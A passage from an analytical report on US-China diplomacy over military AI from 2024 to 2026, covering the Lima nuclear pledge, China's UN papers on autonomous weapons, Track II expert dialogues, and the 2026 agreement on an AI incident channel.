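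The best argument for the Lima pledge is that Xi made it himself. If PLA officers had lacked a mandate to discuss AI, they could now cite his statement. It covered only a small part of the subject, but that was the part they would have been most afraid to discuss without permission.

The case against the pledge is that both leaders promised something they were going to do anyway. Scharre had called it "a low bar" before they made it, and Sullivan conceded that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and that they had only the timing and setting of the announcement to negotiate. Xi had a particular reason to find the promise easy, because he had spent a decade concentrating military authority in his own hands and was unlikely to give the most important part of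 it to a computer.

This objection is right about the United States, which repeated a policy it already had, but a little too dismissive about China. A secretive military gives something up when its leader describes any part of its nuclear command, even if the description surprises no one. China gave up little, though, so the pledge is only weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept limits on what the PLA wanted to build. A ban on using AI to merge satellite and radar data into a single verdict, for example, would have been a much better test.

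Sullivan's argument depended on a second step, which he could not promise. He told the reporters that he had no assurances from Donald Trump's incoming team. Six months earlier, RSIS (2024) had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the bilateral AI talks. The Lima pledge came with no working group or follow-up meeting in 2024, but the idea survived. When the Chinese government said in September 2026 that AI in general must stay under human control, Lonergan saw a similarity to the pledge.

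### The meeting in Laos that did not happen

The presidents had also affirmed in Lima that the military channels should continue. Three days later, before a gathering of Asian defence officials in Laos, a senior American defence official told reporters that Dong had declined to meet Austin there. According to Robertson, China gave American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason. The official doubted this was sincere and recalled the earlier reasons for not talking, including sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit.

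The doubt is reasonable. The latest sales, of radars worth up to $828 million and air defences worth up to $1.16 billion, dated from late October. Xi already knew about them when he met Biden in Lima and agreed that the militaries should keep talking. Beijing evidently thought the sales serious enough to cancel a meeting of defence ministers but not one of presidents. Austin also had only two months left in office, so China could protest by refusing to meet him without giving up much dialogue. The American official did not know whether the refusal began a longer break like the one after Pelosi's visit.

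## Multilateral declarations and expert dialogues, 2016 to 2026

Both governments have said more about military AI to the rest of the world than to each other. Chinese diplomats have submitted papers on autonomous weapons to United Nations meetings since 2016, and American and Chinese experts have met privately since 2019. In 2023, the US State Department wrote a declaration for other governments to join. Diplomats and scholars did most of this talking, so it is hard to tell how far the PLA agreed with China's stated positions.

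### China's papers on autonomous weapons

The UN meetings take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The UN usually defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

China at first seemed more willing than the United States to restrict autonomous weapons by treaty. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China doubted that a machine could tell soldiers from civilians and warned that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start. It supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons, modelled on the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. But it wanted governments to agree on a definition first, and it rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase popular with supporters of a treaty, as too vague.

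China offered its own definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems in April 2018. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) lists its five parts: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns to do things that people did not expect. Kania pointed out that the definition excludes any weapon with an off switch, however autonomous it is otherwise.

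China's 2018 paper no longer backed a treaty, but on 13 April the Chinese delegation said it wanted to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons. It said the ban should cover only their use, which would leave China free to develop them. On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) nevertheless counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. The United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had all rejected one.

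The Chinese government's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed prohibiting weapons with all five characteristics and letting each country decide how to regulate the rest. Hardly any military would want a prohibited weapon, because its own commanders could not call it off and because a weapon that kills regardless of target already violates the laws of war. Kania thought the PLA especially unlikely to use one, because its leaders value central control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much discretion. China could therefore support this ban without giving up anything the PLA was likely to want. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were exporting weapons they advertised as capable of lethal autonomy, which is part of the gap between words and actions that Gregory Allen criticized in his CSIS commentary.

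The narrow definition may not have been meant to mislead. China argued openly in 2022 that a general prohibition could weaken countries' legitimate defences, which is close to the American view. Kania also suggested that the diplomats and the PLA may have held different views. A 2011 PLA dictionary defined an AI weapon much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

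The paper of December 2021 was broader. Xinhua (2021) reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called it the country's first proposal on regulating military AI as a whole. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2021) asked governments to keep weapons under human control, make sure people can suspend them at any time, train operators, and avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could cause serious harm. This is sensible advice about accidents. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) correctly objected that the policy would not stop China from building autonomous weapons, though it would not stop other countries either. China also left "human control" undefined, five years after rejecting a very similar phrase as too vague.

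The 2021 paper called for "policy dialogue and exchanges" as part of making international rules, but it did not propose talks between militaries. A PLA officer who kept AI off a bilateral agenda that year was therefore not contradicting its text, though he was hardly acting in its spirit. The PLA's conduct is harder to reconcile with the 2022 paper, in which China supported exchanges on reducing risk through case studies and scenario workshops. The Pentagon seems to have wanted roughly the same thing. The UN dated the paper 9 August 2022, four days after Beijing cancelled its regular defence talks with the United States. Chinese diplomats may have submitted it before the cancellation, since the session it was written for ended in July.

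Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover much of what could start a crisis. China's 2022 paper excluded drones that only collect intelligence, on the ground that their autonomy raises no humanitarian concern, and early-warning systems would fall outside such a treaty because they are not weapons.

### The American declaration and the summits

The United States preferred voluntary promises, and in February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Governments that join promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also promise to build systems so that they can detect unintended behaviour and switch the systems off. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 governments had joined, including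 Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China and Russia had not.

The State Department launched the declaration at a summit on responsible military AI that the Dutch government hosted in The Hague, the first of three. Each summit also produced its own non-binding text. The American and Chinese positions changed, and neither government has fully explained why.

| Text | United States | China |
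|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The call to action from The Hague was very general, while the Seoul blueprint was more specific and included human control over nuclear weapons. China refused to endorse the blueprint, but two months later Xi Jinping made a narrower pledge in Lima. That pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the blueprint covered the actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision, which would include warning systems and the advice that reaches a leader. China may have accepted in Lima the part of the Seoul language that revealed least about its command system, or it may have preferred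 to make such a promise to Washington alone.

At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China declined to sign, although it sent a delegation under Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. Li told the summit that weapons must always remain under human control, that China would not join an AI arms race, and that it would "maintain policy transparency".

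Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave several reasons for the refusal. Jin wrote that the text was vague and favoured countries that already led in military AI, while China was catching up and needed room to develop its own systems. Jin also thought both powers saw little value in a non-binding declaration. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a text that bound no one would not have limited China's development. The wish for room to develop is the most believable reason.

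Jin attributed the American refusal to fear of losing a technological lead. That is a Chinese newspaper's guess, but it fits Donald Trump's later reluctance to accept new guardrails. By then the United States had changed its position more than China had, since it had endorsed the summit texts of 2023 and 2024.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons finished three years of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the treaty's review conference in November start negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). But the CCW works by consensus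 among 128 countries, so a single state could block the negotiations.

The conference ended in a compromise on 21 November after an all-night session. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing laws of war already covered the subject. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that the glass could look half empty.

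Press accounts blame Washington and Moscow for the weaker mandate, and do not name China among the countries that blocked a stronger one. In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". As long as other countries are blocking one, China does not have to say which conditions it means. It may have to be clearer during the drafting. A text that adopted the five-part definition would prohibit almost nothing, so the states that want a treaty will presumably press China to drop it.

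### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Diplomats use the term Track II for meetings between former officials and scholars, to distinguish them from official talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run the best-documented Track II dialogue on military AI since October 2019. Fu Ying and the retired American general John Allen led it at first. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for it, and the two teams met in neutral countries. They had held nine meetings by February 2024.

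By April 2024 the experts had agreed that AI weapons must be able to comply with the laws of war and remain under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

They also compiled the glossary of August 2024, which they have extended twice since. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) sets American and Chinese definitions side by side, and the teams did not try to merge them. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon policy chief, who took part, nevertheless described the glossary as a common framework, according to China Daily. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, thought its value lay in "understanding why we define things differently".

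The American and Chinese definitions of an autonomous weapon differ in ways that could cause confusion in an emergency. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. China's 2018 definition would exclude the same weapon if an operator could still switch it off. If an American officer reported a fault in an "autonomous weapon", a Chinese officer who relied on that definition might think that nobody could stop the weapon.

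### What the experts thought could go wrong

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint publication by four participants, two from each country, lead author Sisson divides a crisis caused by military AI into four phases: a trigger, a machine's action, the effect of that action, and the injured state's response. The trigger may be a software error that engineers can identify, an error inside the model that they cannot, or a natural disturbance that distorts a signal. It may also be a government's deliberate or accidental use of a system that disrupts or destroys something. If the injured state responds with its own AI systems, those can fail too.

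Sisson suggested the two governments could rank these dangers by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua replied that nobody can calculate the probabilities, because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. He preferred to begin with systems close to deployment, and proposed accidental escalation on land borders and in contested waters as test cases. He also warned that in many systems nominally under human control, the person does little more than give formal approval.

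Kahl made most of the practical proposals. He wanted the two countries to add to the Lima pledge a promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. He also recommended a joint list of failure types and standard procedures for communicating when an AI system has unintended effects. Under his proposals, each military would notify the other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and share safety lessons afterwards, and a human would have to authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea and in the air. He suggested that the two sides explain how they test their systems without handing over code.

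Kahl conceded that much of this would be hard to check. An observer cannot tell from outside whether a drone uses AI, and a military that opened its software to inspection might reveal how to defeat it.

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, was more doubtful about starting with practical steps. She argued that rebuilding basic trust was "the only viable path forward", and named export controls among the American measures that China sees as containment. If the two countries had to trust each other first, they might wait a long time for an incident procedure, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on one in 1972 without much trust. Xiao has since put more weight on practical steps. In May 2026 she called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents and for joint or parallel scenario exercises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. That September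 she argued for cooperation alongside competition in her article *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

In the same month as Xiao's proposals, Sun suggested extending the nuclear pledge to Britain, France and Russia, and working out detailed controls to go with it. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic.

### Did the dialogue influence governments?

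The Brookings Institution counts agreement on human control of nuclear decisions among the dialogue's "significant contributions". The dates and wording are consistent with the dialogue having some influence on the Lima pledge. The experts published their position seven months before the pledge. They referred to the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and the presidents referred to "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pentagon's own 2022 policy and the Seoul blueprint also covered the actions that inform and execute that decision.

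But two governments looking for a minimal commitment they could both accept might have arrived at the same short phrase on their own. The American commission on AI had already recommended in 2021, before the Brookings and Tsinghua teams announced their agreement, that Washington seek such a commitment from Beijing. Official diplomacy may also deserve some credit. The newsletter that reported Xiao's proposals traces the pledge to the official Geneva meeting of May 2024, and the American readout from Lima described the presidents' discussion of AI as building on their governments' own dialogue and their resolutions at the United Nations.

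Participants such as Kahl and Fu had held high office and knew serving officials, so ideas could easily have passed between the experts and the governments. There seems to be no public evidence that they did, such as a draft that the experts passed to officials or testimony from an official who had not taken part in the dialogues. There also seems to be no such evidence that the dialogues led to the AI incident channel. Participants recommended something like it before the governments agreed to it in September 2026, but so did other people.

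### What scholars can say about the PLA

A more basic objection is that such meetings can't reveal what the PLA intends, however many are held. Allen wrote that experience had shown there was "no substitute" for direct talks between the Pentagon and the PLA. He was comparing them with the Chinese foreign ministry's statements at the United Nations, but the point applies even more strongly to university researchers, who don't command forces or speak for the state. A Chinese scholar may describe PLA policy accurately, repeat an approved position or express a private hope, and American participants have little way to tell which.

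David Edelman, an American participant, answered a milder version of this criticism in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He agreed that the participants "are not the government". He said they explore ideas rather than policies, which they can do safely because governments can deny any connection with the results. He added that serving officials have no time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each question. Ryan Hass, who interviewed him and also takes part, said that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing while others advanced the discussion significantly.

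This is a good reason to hold the meetings, but it also supports the point about the PLA, because the Pentagon cannot treat what the Chinese participants say as a commitment if Beijing can disown it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, argued for official talks in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), saying that it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China".

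China-US Focus criticizes unofficial AI dialogues for a different reason, that most participants are foreign-policy and military specialists and too few understand the technology. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, do bring together leading computer scientists from China and the West, but they deal mainly with the loss of human control over advanced AI rather than its military use.

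## The AI Dialogue and the agreement on an incident channel, 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's administration did not arrange a second round of official AI talks in 2025, although the two governments had agreed on one after Geneva. Many people had expected the administration to arrange it, according to Geopolitechs. The administration had little enthusiasm for AI safety talks, and its AI negotiations with China mainly concerned access to chips and computing power.

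The administration does not seem to have explained its lack of interest, though Trump came close in May 2026. When Fox News asked him whether the two countries might agree on guardrails for AI, he said it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". He also described AI as a race that one country would win. A government that sees AI this way has little reason to seek a safety forum with its main rival.

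Some Chinese scholars, who were not speaking for the government, wanted the talks back before Washington did. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference a month later.

### The alarm over Mythos

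On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for the effort to restart the talks. An attacker can exploit such a flaw until someone else finds and fixes it, so a model that finds flaws is as useful for breaking into networks as for protecting them. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations protect their systems. By July it covered 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

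*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Mythos raised concern at a high level in both countries. The two governments probably feared different things. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent talked about keeping models like Mythos away from non-state actors, which include criminals and terrorists. Beijing had reason to worry that an American company held a tool for finding holes in Chinese networks and would not share it.

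While the US government prepared to discuss safe practice with China, it was still changing its policy on who could use these models. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable but still reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users.

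Mythos explains the change in Washington better than anything else on the public record, and Bessent cited it when he announced that the two countries would talk. But it was probably not the only cause of the revival. Trump's visit to Beijing in May would have needed some announcements in any case, and the calls from Zhao and Fu came before April.

### From Beijing to New York

Bessent made that announcement on CNBC during the Beijing summit. He said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the purpose was to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not mention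 non-state actors or any other danger, and neither he nor Bessent mentioned armed forces.

Preparations for the talks took all summer. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two sides would meet to discuss the risks of their most advanced models and the tensions caused by competition.

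Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. The Americans proposed a dialogue through which each government would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. According to Lonergan, Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. This was already broader than his aim in May, because a national-security incident could begin with a government's own system as well as with a criminal who had obtained a model.

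The Chinese described the weekend mainly as a trade meeting. It was the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and tariffs took up much of the agenda. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) listed AI after the economic subjects. On 24 September, commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). His remarks in that report did not mention the American proposal for alerts.

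### Two texts from Washington

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. The White House published its list of results, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on Friday, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own on Saturday. The Chinese list placed AI between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The American wording in this table is as The Korea Times quoted it.

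| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
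| Channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |

The two texts are so similar that negotiators must have settled most of the wording together. Both refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the first. Both also record an agreement to establish an incident channel, but neither says that one exists yet.

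The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese officials have continued to do so. Xi may have gone along with Trump's preference in conversation and seen no need to act on it, or the White House may have overstated what he said. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

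The name could cause a small practical problem. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses human abilities, which no military drone does. If a Chinese official read the American term that way, an "SI incident" would exclude a drone with faulty navigation software. The executive order uses the new term to replace the old one, so Washington presumably doesn't intend the narrower meaning. The two governments could clarify this with one sentence in any rules they write for the channel.

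### What the governments have not published

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the American fact sheet contains no definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it is also unclear how serious an incident must be before either side uses the channel, or what notice each would give. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nothing published requires the side that receives a warning to reply.

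The American and Chinese negotiators probably agreed on the idea in September and postponed the details. The governments may have settled some of these points privately, but a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the same general purpose, publicly listed the events that required notice.

EconoTimes paraphrased Bessent as wanting each government to be able to alert the other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with "its models". This would work for a government that knows its own system has failed, but it would not clearly cover a destroyer's captain who sees a Chinese drone behaving strangely and wants Beijing to explain it, or a government whose warning system falsely reports an attack by the other.

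It also fits poorly with the way Chinese companies distribute their models. Almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander note, so users can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. If a criminal group abroad used a modified Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government might learn of it from the victims, too late to give a prompt warning.

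ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and called the Chinese statement "light on details". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive, and saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an attempt to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two presidents. That is a reasonable account of the intention, but achieving it depends on officials doing the work that the September texts left undone.

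### The dispute over global rules

The two governments also disagreed about where their dialogue should lead. After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported.

On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel but was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 23 October Wang Yi, the foreign minister, went further and told two American visitors, including the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, that the two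 countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

The two sides don't need to settle this argument to set up an incident channel, because a warning about a runaway program is equally useful whatever the recipient thinks of the United Nations. The dialogue is more vulnerable to the disagreement, because if Chinese delegates use its sessions to promote global standards and American delegates have instructions to refuse, the sessions could go much as the Geneva talks did in 2024.

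### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times. He also warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests coincided.

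Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi still met on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. They talked for about an hour (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In his opening remarks, Trump spoke about Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and sales of American farm goods. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer something easy that would show results.

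As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a separate session of the AI Dialogue in November. Two days before the presidents met, EconoTimes described the exchange as still due, and neither government seems to have announced a date, a delegation or a result since then. Officials may have met without publicity. The exchange may also have been the presidents' own conversation, since The Korea Times had suggested in September that the American text referred to the Shenzhen meeting. In that case the governments barely kept their promise, because two presidents with an hour for all their business could not have compared methods for testing AI models.

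There is no record that the incident channel operates. Neither government has reported a test message, named an office that would answer or described a warning sent through it. The channel could operate without leaving public traces, but governments usually announce the opening of a hotline, and both governments had publicised the plan for this one.

### The statement on human involvement

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes two versions of the agreement from the interview. The broader one was that humans should always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the narrower one was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

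The broader version would bar a drone from deciding by itself to fire on a patrol boat, but the narrower one probably would not, because a single shot is not a major operation. Neither version defines involvement, so an officer who approves a list of targets in the morning might count as involved in everything the machines do that afternoon. The report also says the agreement requires "other safeguards", but does not say what they are.

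The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting only partly supports Bessent, because in it Xi calls for human control of AI but does not mention military operations. China's formal account of the Lima meeting also left out a sentence on military AI, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong. Xi could easily have accepted the substance, since the Chinese defence ministry had called in March for human control of all AI weapons. Bessent was probably reporting something the Chinese side had said or agreed to, perhaps in more general words than his.

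Still, the Lima pledge is better evidence of a Chinese commitment than the agreement on major military operations. Both governments published the same sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024, whereas the evidence for the later agreement is a television interview with the US Treasury Secretary. There is no sign that the Pentagon or the PLA has turned that agreement into an order, and the only Chinese statement of what Xi promised is the general call for human control.

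Even a firm version of the agreement would do little to prevent accidents, because a rule about who launches an operation does not stop a sensor from misidentifying a ship. It would help mainly after an accident. If both governments had publicly promised that a person would decide on any major attack, an American commander would have slightly more reason to treat a lone drone's attack as a malfunction. That reason would be fairly weak, because a government planning an attack could make the same promise.

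### What it means that the Treasury leads

The Treasury has the leading role because Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting to negotiate tariffs when they added AI to their agenda. No published account of the New York talks seems to mention an official from the Pentagon or the PLA, and the two militaries have a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communication.

The Treasury may not run the dialogue permanently. The Chinese commerce ministry promised to follow up on the September talks through the economic and trade mechanism, but the Chinese list separates AI from the economic results, and the foreign ministry speaks for the dialogue in public. MacCarthy and Schonander also repeat a rumour from July that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee. His seniority would give the talks authority, but Paul Triolo, an industry analyst they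 quote, thought sending him would help only if both sides also brought experts in cyber operations, intelligence and AI.

A link between the Treasury and a vice premier might stay open if another dispute over Taiwan led Beijing to suspend the defence talks. China has repeatedly cut military contacts to show displeasure, while the trade negotiators had reached their eighth round of talks by September. The vice premier, He Lifeng, is also senior enough to get a question to Xi quickly.

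The disadvantages are probably greater for a military incident. Suppose a Chinese drone rammed an American ship and the Treasury asked its Chinese counterpart for an explanation. The vice premier's staff would not know the answer and could not order the PLA to provide one. They would have to ask the Central Military Commission, perhaps through Xi's office, while the American commander decided what to do next. The Treasury would have to ask the Pentagon for the ship's own account, though the president could insist on a quick reply. Officials without military training would also be relaying details, such as the drone's course and whether it was armed, and a small mistake could matter.

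Trade disputes could disrupt the channel too. The truce that suspends the two countries' higher tariffs runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng. If it collapsed, the people responsible for AI warnings would also be fighting over tariffs, and one side might start to treat a prompt answer as a concession. It would be safer to give the channel its own staff, with a duty officer from each military, whoever chairs the dialogue.

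### A narrow agenda or a wide one

MacCarthy and Schonander argue for keeping the dialogue small. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they assess a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests models before release and how it limits the dangers it finds. They take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, each government adopts the precautions it thinks sensible without waiting for the other to do the same.

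They would leave out export controls, China's support for open-source models and its access to the best American models. They want the two sides to share information rather than bargain over concessions. China would see American pressure over open-source models as an attempt to hold back its industry, which would give its experts a reason to say as little as possible.

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, agrees that export controls should stay out of them, but he wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's development of AI and modest ones on American capabilities. Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism in which the governments would define red lines for subjects including AI-enabled cyber operations, the theft of models and "autonomous military escalation". An undated article from Tsinghua CISS similarly recommends agreeing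 on red lines for AI in nuclear command.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would go further and consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. Triolo makes a related argument against Anthropic, which had recommended both tighter controls and deeper engagement on safety. He thinks publicly accusing China of exploiting loopholes will make technical talks harder. The events of November don't settle whether tighter controls hinder talks. Xi met Trump three days after the Commerce Department tightened its rules, which suggests that the controls did not stop the leaders from talking, but there is no record of the working-level exchange due that month.

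One American argument for talks makes sense for Washington but could make China more cautious, because a PLA officer who read it would have good reason to stay away. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat who handled export controls in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco in July that dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going. According to Chow, she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

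The narrow agenda is the better start for civilian AI, where both governments face similar technical problems and neither has to give anything up. But MacCarthy and Schonander were too pessimistic about the incident mechanism. In July they wrote that Triolo's proposal went beyond what anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents, though without the red lines Triolo wanted. MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested a similar step, that each side might promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened.

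Their agenda also provides no place to discuss military AI. Talks about how companies test chatbots before release will not help either navy decide what to do about a drone that fails to follow orders. Triolo's agenda includes military escalation, but the officials who have attended so far could not negotiate it because they do not command or operate military AI systems. Adding the subject would help only if both governments also sent military officers or moved it to the talks their militaries already hold.

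### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in mid-December, at the G20 summit the United States is hosting at Trump's golf resort near Miami. American officials had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet, according to sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026). Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reported, so any result on AI would probably come from the bilateral meeting.

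By 5 December neither government appeared to have published plans for AI at that meeting. Reuters expected the presidents to deal with the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires less than a month later. Those questions could easily take up the whole meeting. But the two governments could use Miami to announce a date for the missing exchange or name the offices that will run the channel, and neither step would require a new concession.

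## The military crisis-communication talks of 2026

The Pentagon and the PLA held their own talks in 2026, run by different officials from those in the AI Dialogue. In September, the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which was to be the main result of the talks. They do not appear to have signed it by 5 December, and the published accounts of their November meetings do not mention AI.

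### How contact recovered in 2025

In late 2024, besides turning down Lloyd Austin, the PLA ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress. The report suggests that Beijing sees military contact as "a tool to punish or reward" Washington rather than as valuable in itself.

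The punishment was selective, however. MMCA delegations discussed safety at sea and in the air in November 2024, the same month Dong Jun declined to meet Austin. They met again in Shanghai on 2 and 3 April 2025, in what StratNews Global calls the first working-level military talks of Donald Trump's second term. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) said the talks were about reducing unsafe and unprofessional behaviour by Chinese forces, though the PLA would have described them differently.

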